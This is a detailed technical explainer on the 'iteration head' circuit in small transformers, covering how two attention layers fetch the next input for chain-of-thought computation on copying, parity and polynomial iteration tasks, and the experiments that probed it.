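# Iteration heads: how transformers carry a result from one written step to the next

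## Iterative tasks, written steps and the parts of a transformer

An iteration head is a circuit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It forms in small transformers trained to carry out a repeated computation one written step at a time. At each step, the circuit brings together, at a single place in the network, the result the model has just written and the next piece of the input, so that the model can compute the next result from them. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) described and named the circuit in *Iteration Head*. The name is slightly misleading, because the circuit spans two attention layers and is not a single attention head.

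Cabannes and colleagues wanted to explain chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes as tokens before its final answer. Writing these steps improves a model's answers on arithmetic and symbolic problems, but it is less clear how a network trained only to predict the next token learns to carry a computation from one written step to the next. Large models are hard to analyze, so the researchers studied tasks small enough to follow by hand.

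### Iterative tasks

A solver can finish an iterative task by updating a state once per input item. Let x_1, x_2, …, x_L be the input items, s_0 a fixed starting state, and s_t the state after t items. Then

s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)

where F, the successor function, stays the same throughout. Computer scientists know this recurrence from the theory of automata, machines that move between a limited number of states as they read symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study it under the name "semiautomaton", and some of their theorems bear directly on what a transformer can do with it.

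Cabannes and colleagues used three such tasks. In binary copying, the inputs are 0s and 1s and F(s, x) = x, so each state equals the current input, regardless of the previous state. In parity, the inputs are also 0s and 1s, the state starts at 0, and F(s, x) is the sum s + x modulo 2. An input of 1 flips the state, like a light switch, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd.

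The third task, polynomial iteration, uses the whole numbers from 0 to 10 with arithmetic modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. It also starts at 0, and its rule is P(s, x) = sx + 1. Here are all the steps for one parity sequence and two polynomial ones:

| Step | Parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 | Polynomial iteration on 3, 5, 2 | Polynomial iteration on 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
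| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 × 3 + 1 = 1 | 0 × 5 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 × 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 × 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 = 2, which is 0 modulo 2 | 6 × 2 + 1 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11 | 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 |
| 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | | |

The parity states are 1, 1, 0, 1. Polynomial iteration gives 1, 6, 2 for the three inputs in one order and 1, 4, 9 for the same inputs in the other. Cabannes and colleagues chose the polynomial because its result depends on the order of the inputs. Shuffling the inputs of a parity problem never changes the final answer, so a network can solve it in many ways without going through the items in turn. An order-dependent iteration rules out some of those ways.

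The first input to the polynomial never affects the result, because it is multiplied by the starting state of 0. Any later input of 0 resets the state to 1.

### From task to sequence

A transformer reads and writes one line of tokens, so the inputs and the states have to share it. Cabannes and colleagues put a token for the problem first, then the inputs, then an end-of-input token (EoI), then the states in order, and last a token that ends the sequence. With positions counted from 0, the parity example looks like this:

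| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end of input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | end |
| Role | problem | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | EoI | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 | end |

Suppose the model has written s_2 and must now predict s_3. It does this at position 7, which holds s_2. It also needs x_3, which is four places back at position 3. In general, the model predicts s_t from the position that holds s_{t-1}, and the input it needs is exactly L places earlier. L varies between sequences, so a fixed rule of looking four places back would work here but fail on a sequence of five inputs. The first state has no earlier result to use, so the end-of-input token takes the place of s_0.

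### The parts of a transformer

Tokens are the units in the model's vocabulary, here the digits and the marker tokens. The network maps each token to a learned vector, called its embedding, and then works on these vectors. In the main experiments of Cabannes and colleagues, each vector had 128 entries.

Attention by itself does not account for token order, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains, so a transformer also needs position encodings. Cabannes and colleagues used a learned vector for each position and added it to the token's embedding. With enough dimensions, training can put token and position in different directions of the same space, so later layers can extract either one almost as if the two vectors had been concatenated.

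An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query, a key and a value from the vector there. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values. Loosely, the query specifies what to look for, the key is what the query is matched against, and the value is the information the head moves. The head works as a pointer when almost all the weight is on one position, and as a plain average when the weight is spread evenly.

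The residual stream is the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The position that holds s_{t-1} therefore still holds it after an attention layer adds information from other positions.

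After the attention heads, each layer has a feedforward part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the original design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it is two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, applied separately and identically at every position. An MLP can combine information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. It is therefore a natural place to compute F in an iterative task, provided that attention has already brought x_t to that position.

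At the top of the network, a final linear map and another softmax turn the vector at a position into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct next token. During training, the sequence contains the correct earlier states, which researchers call teacher forcing. When the model runs on its own, it appends each prediction to the sequence and reads it back as input, so one wrong state can make later states wrong too.

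### Why written steps help

During one prediction, information moves only upward through the layers. A head in the second layer can read what the first layer wrote, at its own position or an earlier one, but no layer can run again on its own output. Suppose a transformer has to give the final state of polynomial iteration on 3, 5, 2 without writing any intermediate states. The direct method computes s_1, then s_2 from s_1, then s_3 from s_2. Each update needs a later layer than the previous one, so this method uses one layer per input item, and a two-layer network can complete only two of the three updates.

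Writing the states out in full also shows the difficulty. The third state is s_3 = x_3x_2 + x_3 + 1, and in general s_L contains the product of every input from x_2 to x_L. Cabannes and colleagues suggest treating the output of an attention layer as a polynomial of degree at most three in its inputs, because the layer multiplies queries, keys and values together. Two layers then reach degree nine, and three layers reach 27. This model is rough, since it leaves out the softmax and the MLPs, but it shows why a product of thirty inputs is hard to compute with two layers.

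Writing the states down gives the model the full depth of the network for each step. Once it has written 6 as its second state, the 6 is a token like any other and enters at the bottom of the network for the next prediction. The model then only has to apply F once, to 6 and 2. A standard transformer can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only through written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this point to give a formal measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything.

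Theorems support this picture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, given T written steps and vectors whose size grows only with the logarithm of the input length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while a number that grows in proportion to the length adds more on sequential problems. The format above has one written state for each input, so its number of steps grows in proportion to the length.

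Large models face the limit too. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), the best language models managed at most eight planning steps inside one prediction on path-finding problems where training rewarded only success at the task. More layers would allow more steps, but Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the depth available between written tokens in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

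### Shortcuts, and the exception for parity

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out L dependent steps with far fewer than L layers if it combines the updates before applying them to any state. In polynomial iteration, an input of 5 turns s into 5s + 1, and a following input of 2 turns that into 2(5s + 1) + 1 = 10s + 3. Applying this one formula to s_1 = 1 replaces both steps and gives 13, which is 2 modulo 11, as in the table. A network can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, so 32 updates take five rounds and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of L.

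Liu and colleagues show that for a large class of rules, which algebraists call solvable, the number of layers need not grow with the input length. The rule sx + 1 modulo 11 belongs to this class, so it is possible to compute it in one pass. However, the depth in their construction grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and this rule has eleven, so the construction may still need many layers. Liu and colleagues also found that trained networks with such shortcuts did poorly on lengths they had not met in training. Written steps are therefore not strictly necessary for any of the three tasks, but they offer a simple method that needs few layers and repeats the same operation however long the input.

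If the length is fixed, parity has an especially simple shortcut, which is to add up the bits and check whether the total is odd. One layer can do this without keeping a running state. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the inputs outputs their average, which for 1, 0, 1, 1 is 3/4. With four bits, the MLP then has to return 1 for averages of 1/4 and 3/4, and 0 for averages of 0, 1/2 and 1.

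That claim depends on the fixed length, because the same average can require different answers at different lengths. An average of 3/4 means three 1s among four inputs, so the parity is 1, but six 1s among eight, so the parity is 0. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every length. They count how many single-bit changes would alter the output. For parity, all n changes do, whereas for a one-layer transformer the average count grows only as fast as the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors. Parity at every length therefore needs at least two layers, and the paper gives a four-layer construction that avoids the more artificial assumptions of earlier ones.

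The summing shortcut also depends on heads that can average. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies an idealised transformer in which each head must pick exactly one position. To compute parity, this model needs a number of written steps that grows in proportion to the input length, and writing out the running parities (1, 1, 0, 1 in the example) achieves that rate. Real heads can either average or focus on one position. We therefore can't tell from a network's correct parity answers alone whether it has learned to point at one input at a time or to add them all up.

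## The two-layer circuit, step by step

To keep track of the running state, a network has to find a different input at each step of the written answer. Cabannes and colleagues describe weights that do this with two transformer layers, each with one attention head. The first layer works out which input is needed, and the second fetches it and computes the next state.

### One step of parity

In the earlier example with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, suppose the model has written s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 1 and must now predict s_3. The derivation omits the problem token and counts from the first input, so the other tokens keep their positions. The end-of-input token is at position 5 and s_2 is at position 7. For an input of length L, the end-of-input token is at position L + 1 and the model predicts s_t from position L + t.

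The first attention layer finds the end-of-input token, which is at position 5 in this example. The query at position 7 matches that token's key, so nearly all the attention weight goes to position 5. The head then copies the position vector of 5 to position 7. The match doesn't depend on where the token is, so the head can use the same query at every step and for every input length.

Position 7 now has two position vectors, its own and the one the head has just brought. From these the first MLP computes

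t = (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1

which here is 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The third input is due.

In the second attention layer, this result becomes a query that matches the key of position 3. That position holds x_3 = 1, and the head copies the 1 to position 7.

The second MLP then has both arguments of F in one place. It adds s_2 = 1 and x_3 = 1 modulo 2, and the model writes 0. The vector at position 7 gathers its contents in this order:

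| After | Previous state | Own position | End-of-input position | Input due | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 7 | | | |
| First attention layer | 1 | 7 | 5 | | |
| First MLP | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | |
| Second attention layer | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The previous state is present from the first row onward. The second MLP uses only the first and last columns, and the circuit uses the three in between to find the right input.

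The same four operations produce the whole answer:

| To predict | From position | Token there | Input due | Token fetched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | 5 | end of input, in place of s_0 = 0 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s_2 | 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| s_3 | 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| s_4 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| end | 9 | 1 | 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 | end of input | end |

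In the first row, the first head attends to its own position because the current token is the end-of-input token. Cabannes and colleagues do not discuss the last row, but it follows from their formula. After the final state, the subtraction gives the position just after the last input, so the second head retrieves the end-of-input token. The second MLP could use that token as the signal to stop.

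The two lookups have to happen in separate layers because the second needs a query built from the result of the first. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads within one layer run in parallel and independently of each other.

### Several pieces of information in one vector

The columns in the first table are a simplification, since all their contents are added into one vector. Write e for a token's embedding and p for a position vector. After the first attention layer, the vector at position 7 is roughly

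e(1) + p_7 + W(e(EoI) + p_5)

where W stands for the weights through which the head passes whatever it copies. Training can choose W so that it discards the token part, e(EoI), and turns p_5 into a direction that nothing else uses. A later layer can then read p_5 without confusing it with p_7.

Two vectors can be recovered from their sum if they lie in known, separate directions. If one part lies along the first axis and the other along the second, (7, 5) can only be (7, 0) + (0, 5), whereas the number 12 might be 7 + 5 or 8 + 4. Real networks also use separate directions, but these are slanted relative to the axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It is therefore no use looking for the previous state in a particular entry of the vector, such as the fortieth.

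*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives a longer sum of this kind. After two heads have acted, the vector at one position is a sum of eight terms, four from tokens and four from positions. The heads' weights rotate the terms into separate subspaces, and a third head could use any of the terms to build its queries and keys.

This depends on having enough dimensions. The longest sequences in Cabannes and colleagues' main experiments had 32 inputs and 67 tokens. With 128 dimensions, each of the 67 positions and each of the 11 digits could have a direction at right angles to all the others, leaving room for copied information. With 16 dimensions, the directions would have to overlap, and reading one piece of information would pick up traces of others.

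### Subtracting positions without numbers

The network represents positions 7 and 5 as learned vectors, so it can't compute the formula for t by ordinary arithmetic. At the start of training, nothing marks position 7 as coming after position 6. To find position 3, the network only needs a query that scores higher with that position's key than with any other key. It doesn't have to produce the number 3. Cabannes and colleagues therefore assign the subtraction to the first MLP together with the query and key weights of the second attention layer.

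A dot product can select position t. If the key at position j is (j, j²) and the query is (2t, −1), the score is 2tj − j², which is largest at j = t. For t = 3, positions 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. A softmax over the positions visible from position 7 puts only about 56 percent of the weight on position 3, but multiplying the query by ten raises that to over 99.9 percent. Training can achieve the same effect by making the model's weights larger.

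In this construction, two dimensions are enough for the lookup, and a linear map can produce the query because 2t is 2(7 − 5 + 1). But this works only because the keys lie on a parabola. Training starts from position vectors with no such order, and the result must work for many cases at once. Lengths 1 to 32 give 528 combinations of L and t. Thirty of them have t = 3, and all thirty must produce a query for the same position.

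Cabannes and colleagues argue that position subtraction is fairly easy in a high-dimensional space, where many sets of weights can line up a large number of vectors. In a low-dimensional space, the vectors have to form special geometric patterns, which their networks had trouble learning. Position subtraction is thus more fragile than the lookup that finds the end-of-input token, which only requires recognizing one distinctive token.

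### The same attention for every rule

The first lookup depends on the end-of-input token and the second on positions, so neither uses the values of the inputs or the states. The attention pattern is therefore the same for 1, 0, 1, 1 as for 0, 0, 0, 0, and the same for copying, parity and polynomial iteration. The attention layers deliver s_{t-1} and x_t, and only the second MLP has to differ between tasks.

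Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. The second head can therefore attend to position 3 regardless of which digit is there, and then copy that digit.

For copying, the second MLP has to pass on x_t and ignore the previous state. For parity, it has to produce the correct next state for each of four combinations of state and input. Polynomial iteration modulo 11 has 121 such combinations. Cabannes and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem to argue that a large enough MLP can represent any such rule, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. If training finds the attention part on one task, a second task could reuse it and would need only a new F.

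The independence from F holds for rules that take one new input per step, in order. Adding two long numbers digit by digit is also an iteration, with the carry as part of the state, but each step needs one digit from each number. This rule would need a second lookup, or a different layout of the inputs, before an MLP could compute it.

### The result just written is already there

Despite the name "iteration head", no head in this circuit looks back at the last result. When the model predicts s_3, the current token is s_2, so the embedding of s_2 is in the residual stream before any attention takes place. The second head attends to x_3, which the model still needs to compute s_3. The only other attention in the circuit goes to the end-of-input token.

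A simple intervention would distinguish the circuit Cabannes and colleagues describe from the more intuitive account, in which the second head carries the previous state forward. Suppose a researcher stops that head at position 7 from attending to any written state, including the one at position 7 itself. The model would fail under the intuitive account, but nothing would change in the circuit they describe. Stopping the same head from attending to position 3 would deprive the model of x_3, and with random inputs its answer would be no better than a coin flip.

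Because the circuit reads the state this way, it also uses whatever the model wrote, right or wrong, without checking it against the earlier inputs. If the model had written s_2 = 0 by mistake, it would then write 1 and 0 where the correct states are 0 and 1, and the states after that would stay flipped. In polynomial iteration, an error of d in one state becomes an error of d times x in the next. Because 11 is prime, the error can't disappear until an input of 0 resets the state.

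### How surveys describe the circuit

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, gives the more intuitive account. It describes the iteration head as an attention head that focuses on the tokens the model has already generated to carry interim results forward. In its example, a "loop counter task", the head attends to "Step 4" to generate "Step 5".

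Cabannes and colleagues do not use such a task, and the example does not fit their circuit. If "Step 4" were the last token, its content would already be in the residual stream, so no head would need to fetch it. A counter also has no new input for the second head to find, because the next number depends only on the last one. Another survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), lists a separate type of head that increments ordinal numbers, which is closer to the counter example.

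Pan and colleagues are right on the broader point that the written states act as an external memory, much like the hidden state that a recurrent neural network passes from one step to the next. But they are wrong about which part of the transformer reads that memory. This mistake could mislead anyone looking for iteration heads in a large model, because a search for heads that attend to earlier results would miss this circuit and pick up others.

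Zheng and colleagues come closer to the original, but they describe the head in two different ways. In a list of specialised heads, they write that the iteration head infers the next state from the current state and the input, but the second MLP does that. Later they go through a parity example with the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and their description matches that of Cabannes and colleagues. The head looks up position t and retrieves the input digit, which the model combines with s_{t-1}. Here t is 6, so the digit is the last one in the input.

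Zheng and colleagues use the name "iteration head" only for the second lookup, not for the whole two-layer circuit. They assign the first lookup to a "mover head", their term for a head that brings information to the position where the model is about to predict.

The parity example also has an end mark after s_{t-1}. Elsewhere Zheng and colleagues define this mark as the position of the last token, in which case it doesn't change the circuit. If it were a separate token, the previous state would no longer be the current token, and the circuit would need another part.

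### When attention has to fetch the previous state

The same counting works for formats of that kind, although Cabannes and colleagues do not work through them. Suppose the model writes a comma after each state. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the end-of-input token is still at position 5, s_1 is at 6, a comma is at 7, s_2 is at 8 and another comma is at 9. The model now predicts s_3 from position 9, where the embedding supplies only a comma, so a head has to fetch s_2 from position 8.

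The subtraction changes as well. Each step now takes two tokens, so the model predicts s_t from position L + 2t − 1. The index of the input it needs is half the distance from the end-of-input token to that position, plus one. Here that gives the correct index, (9 − 5)/2 + 1 = 3.

The simplest repair is to add a second head to the first layer that always attends one place back. With only one head per layer, the second layer's head could instead split its weight between s_2 and x_3. The blend would not show which digit was the state and which was the input. That would be enough for parity and for polynomial iteration, because s + x and sx + 1 stay the same when s and x are swapped. For a rule such as 2s + x, the model would need to tell the two apart.

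A deeper network could instead compute s_3 early, at position 8, where s_2 is the current token, and keep the result in the residual stream while it writes the comma. A head at position 9 would then copy the result. This takes at least three layers, since the result is not ready until the end of the second. The head would attend to the position of the previous state but fetch the next state, and an attention map alone could not show which of the two it fetched.

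Large models also carry information across tokens in this way. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a model that reads images and text to name the letter inside a given shape. The model works out where to look in the image while processing the word for the shape, but it produces its answer at a later colon. When the researchers blocked 16 heads at the colon from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers.

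States that span several tokens raise the same problem. In polynomial iteration modulo 97, for example, suppose each input is a single digit and each state is written as two digits. If the state is 47 and the next input is 3, the next state is 47 × 3 + 1 = 142, which is 45 modulo 97. When the model writes the 4 of 45, its current token is the 7 of 47, so a head has to fetch the old state's other digit. When it writes the 5, its current token is the new 4, and both digits of the old state are at earlier positions.

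For reasoning in ordinary sentences, Cabannes and colleagues imagine that the early layers of a large model could condense a written sentence into something like s_{t-1}, and a sentence of the input into x_t. Later layers would turn the new state back into text. Condensing a sentence into one vector requires attention to its words, so such a model would probably have heads that attend to earlier results. Pan and colleagues' description may therefore fit some large models better than it fits the circuit they attribute it to.

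The need for attention can also come from the architecture. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a one-layer transformer whose MLP receives only the output of the attention layer, with no residual path around it. Each step is a short clause that enters the network as a single vector. A clause such as "b = 4" gives the current state, and an earlier clause such as "c = g(b)" gives the next operation. As in the iteration head, the current state is at the current position, but without a residual path it would be lost, so the model attends to that position to keep the state and to the earlier clause to fetch the operation. Both clauses mention b, so the model can find the earlier one without position subtraction or a second layer.

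## What trained networks learn on copying, parity and polynomial iteration

A two-layer transformer can implement an iteration head, but training could produce a different method. Cabannes and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with all the states written out and examined which positions the attention heads attended to. They then blocked parts of that attention to see whether the answers changed.

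### The training setup

The standard network had two layers, one attention head per layer, vectors of 128 entries and a learned vector for each position. For every length from 1 to 32, the researchers drew 1,024 random input sequences for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs (full passes through the training data) with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Each update used 256 sequences and a fixed learning rate of 0.0003.

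Cabannes and colleagues give a total of 16,384 sequences, calculated as 16 × 1,024, but 32 lengths with 1,024 sequences each make 32,768. Their total would be right for 16 lengths, and they used a maximum length of 16 in a later experiment, with 512 sequences per length. But the accuracy curves for the main experiment include both odd and even lengths up to 32, so the mistake is probably in the total rather than the range. The discrepancy matters mostly for repeating the experiment, because 1,000 epochs could mean either 64,000 or 128,000 weight updates.

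With binary inputs, a network could do well on the shortest sequences by memorizing them. There are only 32 different inputs of length 5, so 1,024 random training sequences of that length will almost certainly include every test input. At length 10, about 63 percent of test inputs also occur in the training set, and at length 20 only about 0.1 percent do. Cabannes and colleagues note that this overlap shrinks exponentially with length, so high accuracy on the longer sequences means that a network can handle inputs that were not in its training set. However, the test set had the same range of lengths as the training set, so it can't show whether the method works on longer inputs.

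### Where the heads attend

In the first experiment, each network learned a single task, either parity or copying. One published attention map shows a parity network reading 29 inputs, with the end-of-input token at position 30. In the first layer, every later position attends to that token. In the second layer, the position that holds s_{t-1} attends to x_t, as the circuit requires; for example, position 40 attends to position 11.

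The attention pattern barely depends on the digits. For a given length, Cabannes and colleagues found that its standard deviation over all the data was negligible, as one would expect of heads that rely on the end-of-input token and on position.

It also counts against a more familiar way of copying, described in *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In this method, a head finds an earlier occurrence of the text the model has just copied and fetches the token that came next. In the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the digit 1 is followed first by 0, then by 1, then by the end-of-input token. A head that matched digits would therefore have to match more than one at a time, and the position it attended to would change with the input.

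An attention map shows only where a head attends, so the researchers had to intervene in the network to learn what the head copies from there and whether the rest of the network uses it.

### Blocking the attention

Cabannes and colleagues patched the attention maps of trained networks. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced the ideal pattern by setting all other attention weights to zero. Removing either the first head's attention to the end-of-input token or the second head's attention to x_t brought performance close to chance.

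The ideal pattern is a good test of how the network gets the previous state, because neither head attends to a written state in that pattern. If a head had to retrieve the previous state, accuracy should have dropped.

This argument has one gap. The circuit doesn't specify what the first head does at the input positions, where the end-of-input token is not yet visible. Cabannes and colleagues don't say whether their patch changed the attention there. If it didn't, the first layer could have added earlier inputs to the vector at x_t, and the second head would have fetched them together with x_t. In a parity network, that might be enough to compute s_t without using s_{t-1}.

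A stricter test would change one written state and check whether all the later ones flip. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar test on other models. Transformers trained to write their steps answered parity problems perfectly at every length from 8 to 256, but when the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to between 49.3 and 50.9 percent. Those models clearly depended on what they had written, although the test checked only the final answer, not each state along the way.

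Removing the attention to x_t is not very informative about the method, since any network that reads x_t through that head would fail without it. Removing the attention to the end-of-input token is more informative, because that token holds no input digit. The second head evidently can't find its target without information that the first head copies from that token.

In the circuit, that something is the token's position. One way to check would be to swap in a different position vector. In the earlier example with four inputs, the first head brings the vector for position 5 to position 7, and the second head then attends to x_3. Replacing that vector with the one for position 6 should move the second head's attention to x_2, because 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. Cabannes and colleagues do not report this kind of test or give exact accuracies for the patching tests they did run.

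They also checked which part of the network computes F. Retraining only the second MLP was enough to turn a copying network into a parity network, as expected from the circuit. But in more general settings, they found F spread over the second MLP, the weights through which the second head copies values, and the final linear map.

### Why short sequences come first

Cabannes and colleagues plotted accuracy on parity during training for every third length from 8 to 32. The network learned short sequences quickly and long ones later. The curves look like staircases, with flat stretches between sudden rises. The researchers point to similar curves in other work on neural network training but do not study them in detail.

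The training data would favour short sequences in any case. Every sequence has a first input, so the network is trained to fetch x_1 at all 32 lengths, but x_8 at only 25 and x_32 at only one. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. A network that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will get 92 percent of answers with 8 states entirely right, but only 72 percent of answers with 32. These two effects can explain the order in which the network learns the lengths, but not the sudden rises.

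### Two layers, one layer and no written steps

For polynomial iteration with sx + 1 modulo 11, Cabannes and colleagues compared a two-layer model that wrote its steps, a two-layer model that gave only the final answer, and a one-layer model that wrote its steps. They tested each across many embedding dimensions and maximum lengths. After 1,000 epochs, the two-layer model that wrote its steps clearly performed best.

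The network without written steps has to compute a long product of inputs in a single prediction, which is hard with two layers. The one-layer network does write its steps, but it has difficulty because its attention head can't locate the input needed for the next step.

With four inputs, position 7 (counting the problem token as position 0) holds s_2 and the network needs x_3, but with five inputs it holds s_1 and the network needs x_2. The head's score for position 3 depends only on the contents of positions 7 and 3, and neither holds any information about the length. A one-layer network has no earlier layer to bring this information to position 7. The head could split its weight between x_2 and x_3, but then the MLP would receive a blend and couldn't reliably separate the two digits.

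The iteration head needs its first layer because sequence length varies. If all sequences had the same length, position 7 would always need the same input. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a version of parity with fixed-length inputs and written steps. After training, its head puts almost all its weight on a single input at each step.

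### The peakiness score

Inspecting the attention maps of hundreds of networks by eye is impractical, so Cabannes and colleagues defined a peakiness score. For each layer, the score is the share of positions at which the expected token receives more than half of the head's attention. The expected token is the end-of-input token in the first layer and x_t in the second.

At most one token can get more than half the attention weight, so a high score means that the head usually puts most of its weight on the right token. But the score is the same whether that token gets 51 percent of the weight or 99.9 percent, and at 51 percent almost half of the head's output comes from other tokens.

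The researchers calculated the score for networks trained on polynomial iteration with different dimensions and maximum lengths. The first layer almost always learned to find the end-of-input token. The exceptions were networks trained only on very short sequences, which may have found a separate solution for each length. The second layer varied much more and often missed the expected input when the dimension was small. Accuracy also fell as the dimension shrank. This fits the idea that position subtraction is the fragile part of the circuit, since the first-layer lookup kept working in the same networks.

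Cabannes and colleagues ran each combination of dimension and length only once, with a fixed random seed. Networks with nearly the same settings sometimes came out differently, which they attribute to randomness between runs. The broad trend is fairly reliable because it rests on many networks, but the result for any one combination is not. Results varied more on parity. In a separate experiment with 100 runs, the peakiness of the second layer differed widely between parity networks. Other circuits also appeared more often in the parity sweep.

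### Heads that look only at every second input

Some small networks found a way to make position subtraction easier. While the network reads the inputs, the first head attends one place back, so that each position comes to hold its own input and the one before. The second head then needs to visit only the even positions. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the lookups would go like this:

| To predict | Input needed | Second head attends to | Inputs held there |
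|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | x_1 = 1 | position 2 | x_1 and x_2 |
| s_2 | x_2 = 0 | position 2 | x_1 and x_2 |
| s_3 | x_3 = 1 | position 4 | x_3 and x_4 |
| s_4 | x_4 = 1 | position 4 | x_3 and x_4 |

With up to 32 inputs, the second head now has to distinguish 16 targets instead of 32, but a later part of the network must pick the right one of two inputs, depending on whether t is odd or even. The first head can do both of its jobs because it attends to the previous position only at input positions and to the end-of-input token only at later positions.

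A network like this still iterates, because it reads the previous state from the residual stream, retrieves the next input and applies F. But its second head attends to the expected position only when t is even, so its peakiness score would be about one half even if every answer were right. A low score therefore shows that a network departs from the standard pattern, but the network may still be iterating.

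Larger networks can also depart from the pattern by spreading the same lookups across several heads in different layers. Cabannes and colleagues saw this in the attention maps of a transformer they trained with three layers and two heads per layer. They recognised the lookups because they already knew what to look for, and they report no patching for this network. If several heads do the same lookup, blocking one of them might have little effect, and a search for one head with a clean diagonal pattern could miss the circuit.

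### Do the positions need a special geometry?

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes learn to arrange the numbers in regular patterns such as circles. Cabannes and colleagues expected position subtraction to produce similar patterns, especially when the position vectors had few dimensions and thus little room for other arrangements.

On parity, networks with very small position vectors did not form an iteration head. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the token vectors at 32 dimensions and varied how many of those dimensions the positions could use, from 2 to 32. They also compared learned position vectors with frozen ones, which stay at their starting values throughout training. Freezing them made little difference on parity or polynomial iteration.

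The network therefore doesn't have to arrange its position vectors in any order, such as along a parabola, to subtract them. With enough dimensions, the first MLP and the second head's query and key weights can adapt to position vectors that stay fixed during training. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to overparameterization, meaning the network has more adjustable weights than the task requires.

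### Parity by other routes

Cabannes and colleagues repeated the comparison of layers and written steps on parity, this time training for 5,000 epochs. They also removed the overlap between the training and test sets for lengths up to about 10 by generating every possible sequence once and splitting the sequences evenly between the two sets.

With an embedding dimension of 32 and sequence lengths up to 32, the two-layer network did better when it gave the final answer directly than when it wrote out its steps. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to position subtraction, which is hard to learn in so few dimensions, while adding up at most 32 bits is easier.

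When the length L varies, the summing shortcut needs the length as well as the average of the inputs. If the model answers from the end-of-input token, that token's position vector supplies the length, because the token is at position L + 1. For lengths 1 to 32, summing involves 560 combinations of length and number of 1s, and the iteration head involves 528 combinations of length and step, so the number of cases can't explain why summing is easier. A more likely reason is that averaging gives the MLP a quantity that already rises with the number of 1s, whereas the position vectors start out unordered.

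At larger dimensions the result reversed. The network with written steps learned the underlying rule, while the network without them tended to fit the training sequences without generalising to new ones. Cabannes and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

A later theoretical paper, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), also finds an advantage for written steps. It derives a guarantee on how well transformers learn parity over all the input bits, and the guarantee is much better when the training data include the intermediate steps. The weaker guarantee without those steps doesn't prove that learning fails, so it doesn't conflict with a small network learning to add up 32 bits.

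A network can benefit from training on intermediate results even if it never writes them down. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models that wrote no steps solved parity in 15 of 18 runs when training also included the running results as targets.

More surprisingly, a one-layer transformer in the 2024 experiments learned to write correct parity steps. It can't have used an iteration head, which needs two attention layers, so a correct list of running parities is poor evidence that a model has one. Cabannes and colleagues conclude that fundamentally different circuits can solve the task, but they do not work out how the one-layer model does it. The result is consistent with the theorem that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, because the lengths in the experiments had an upper limit.

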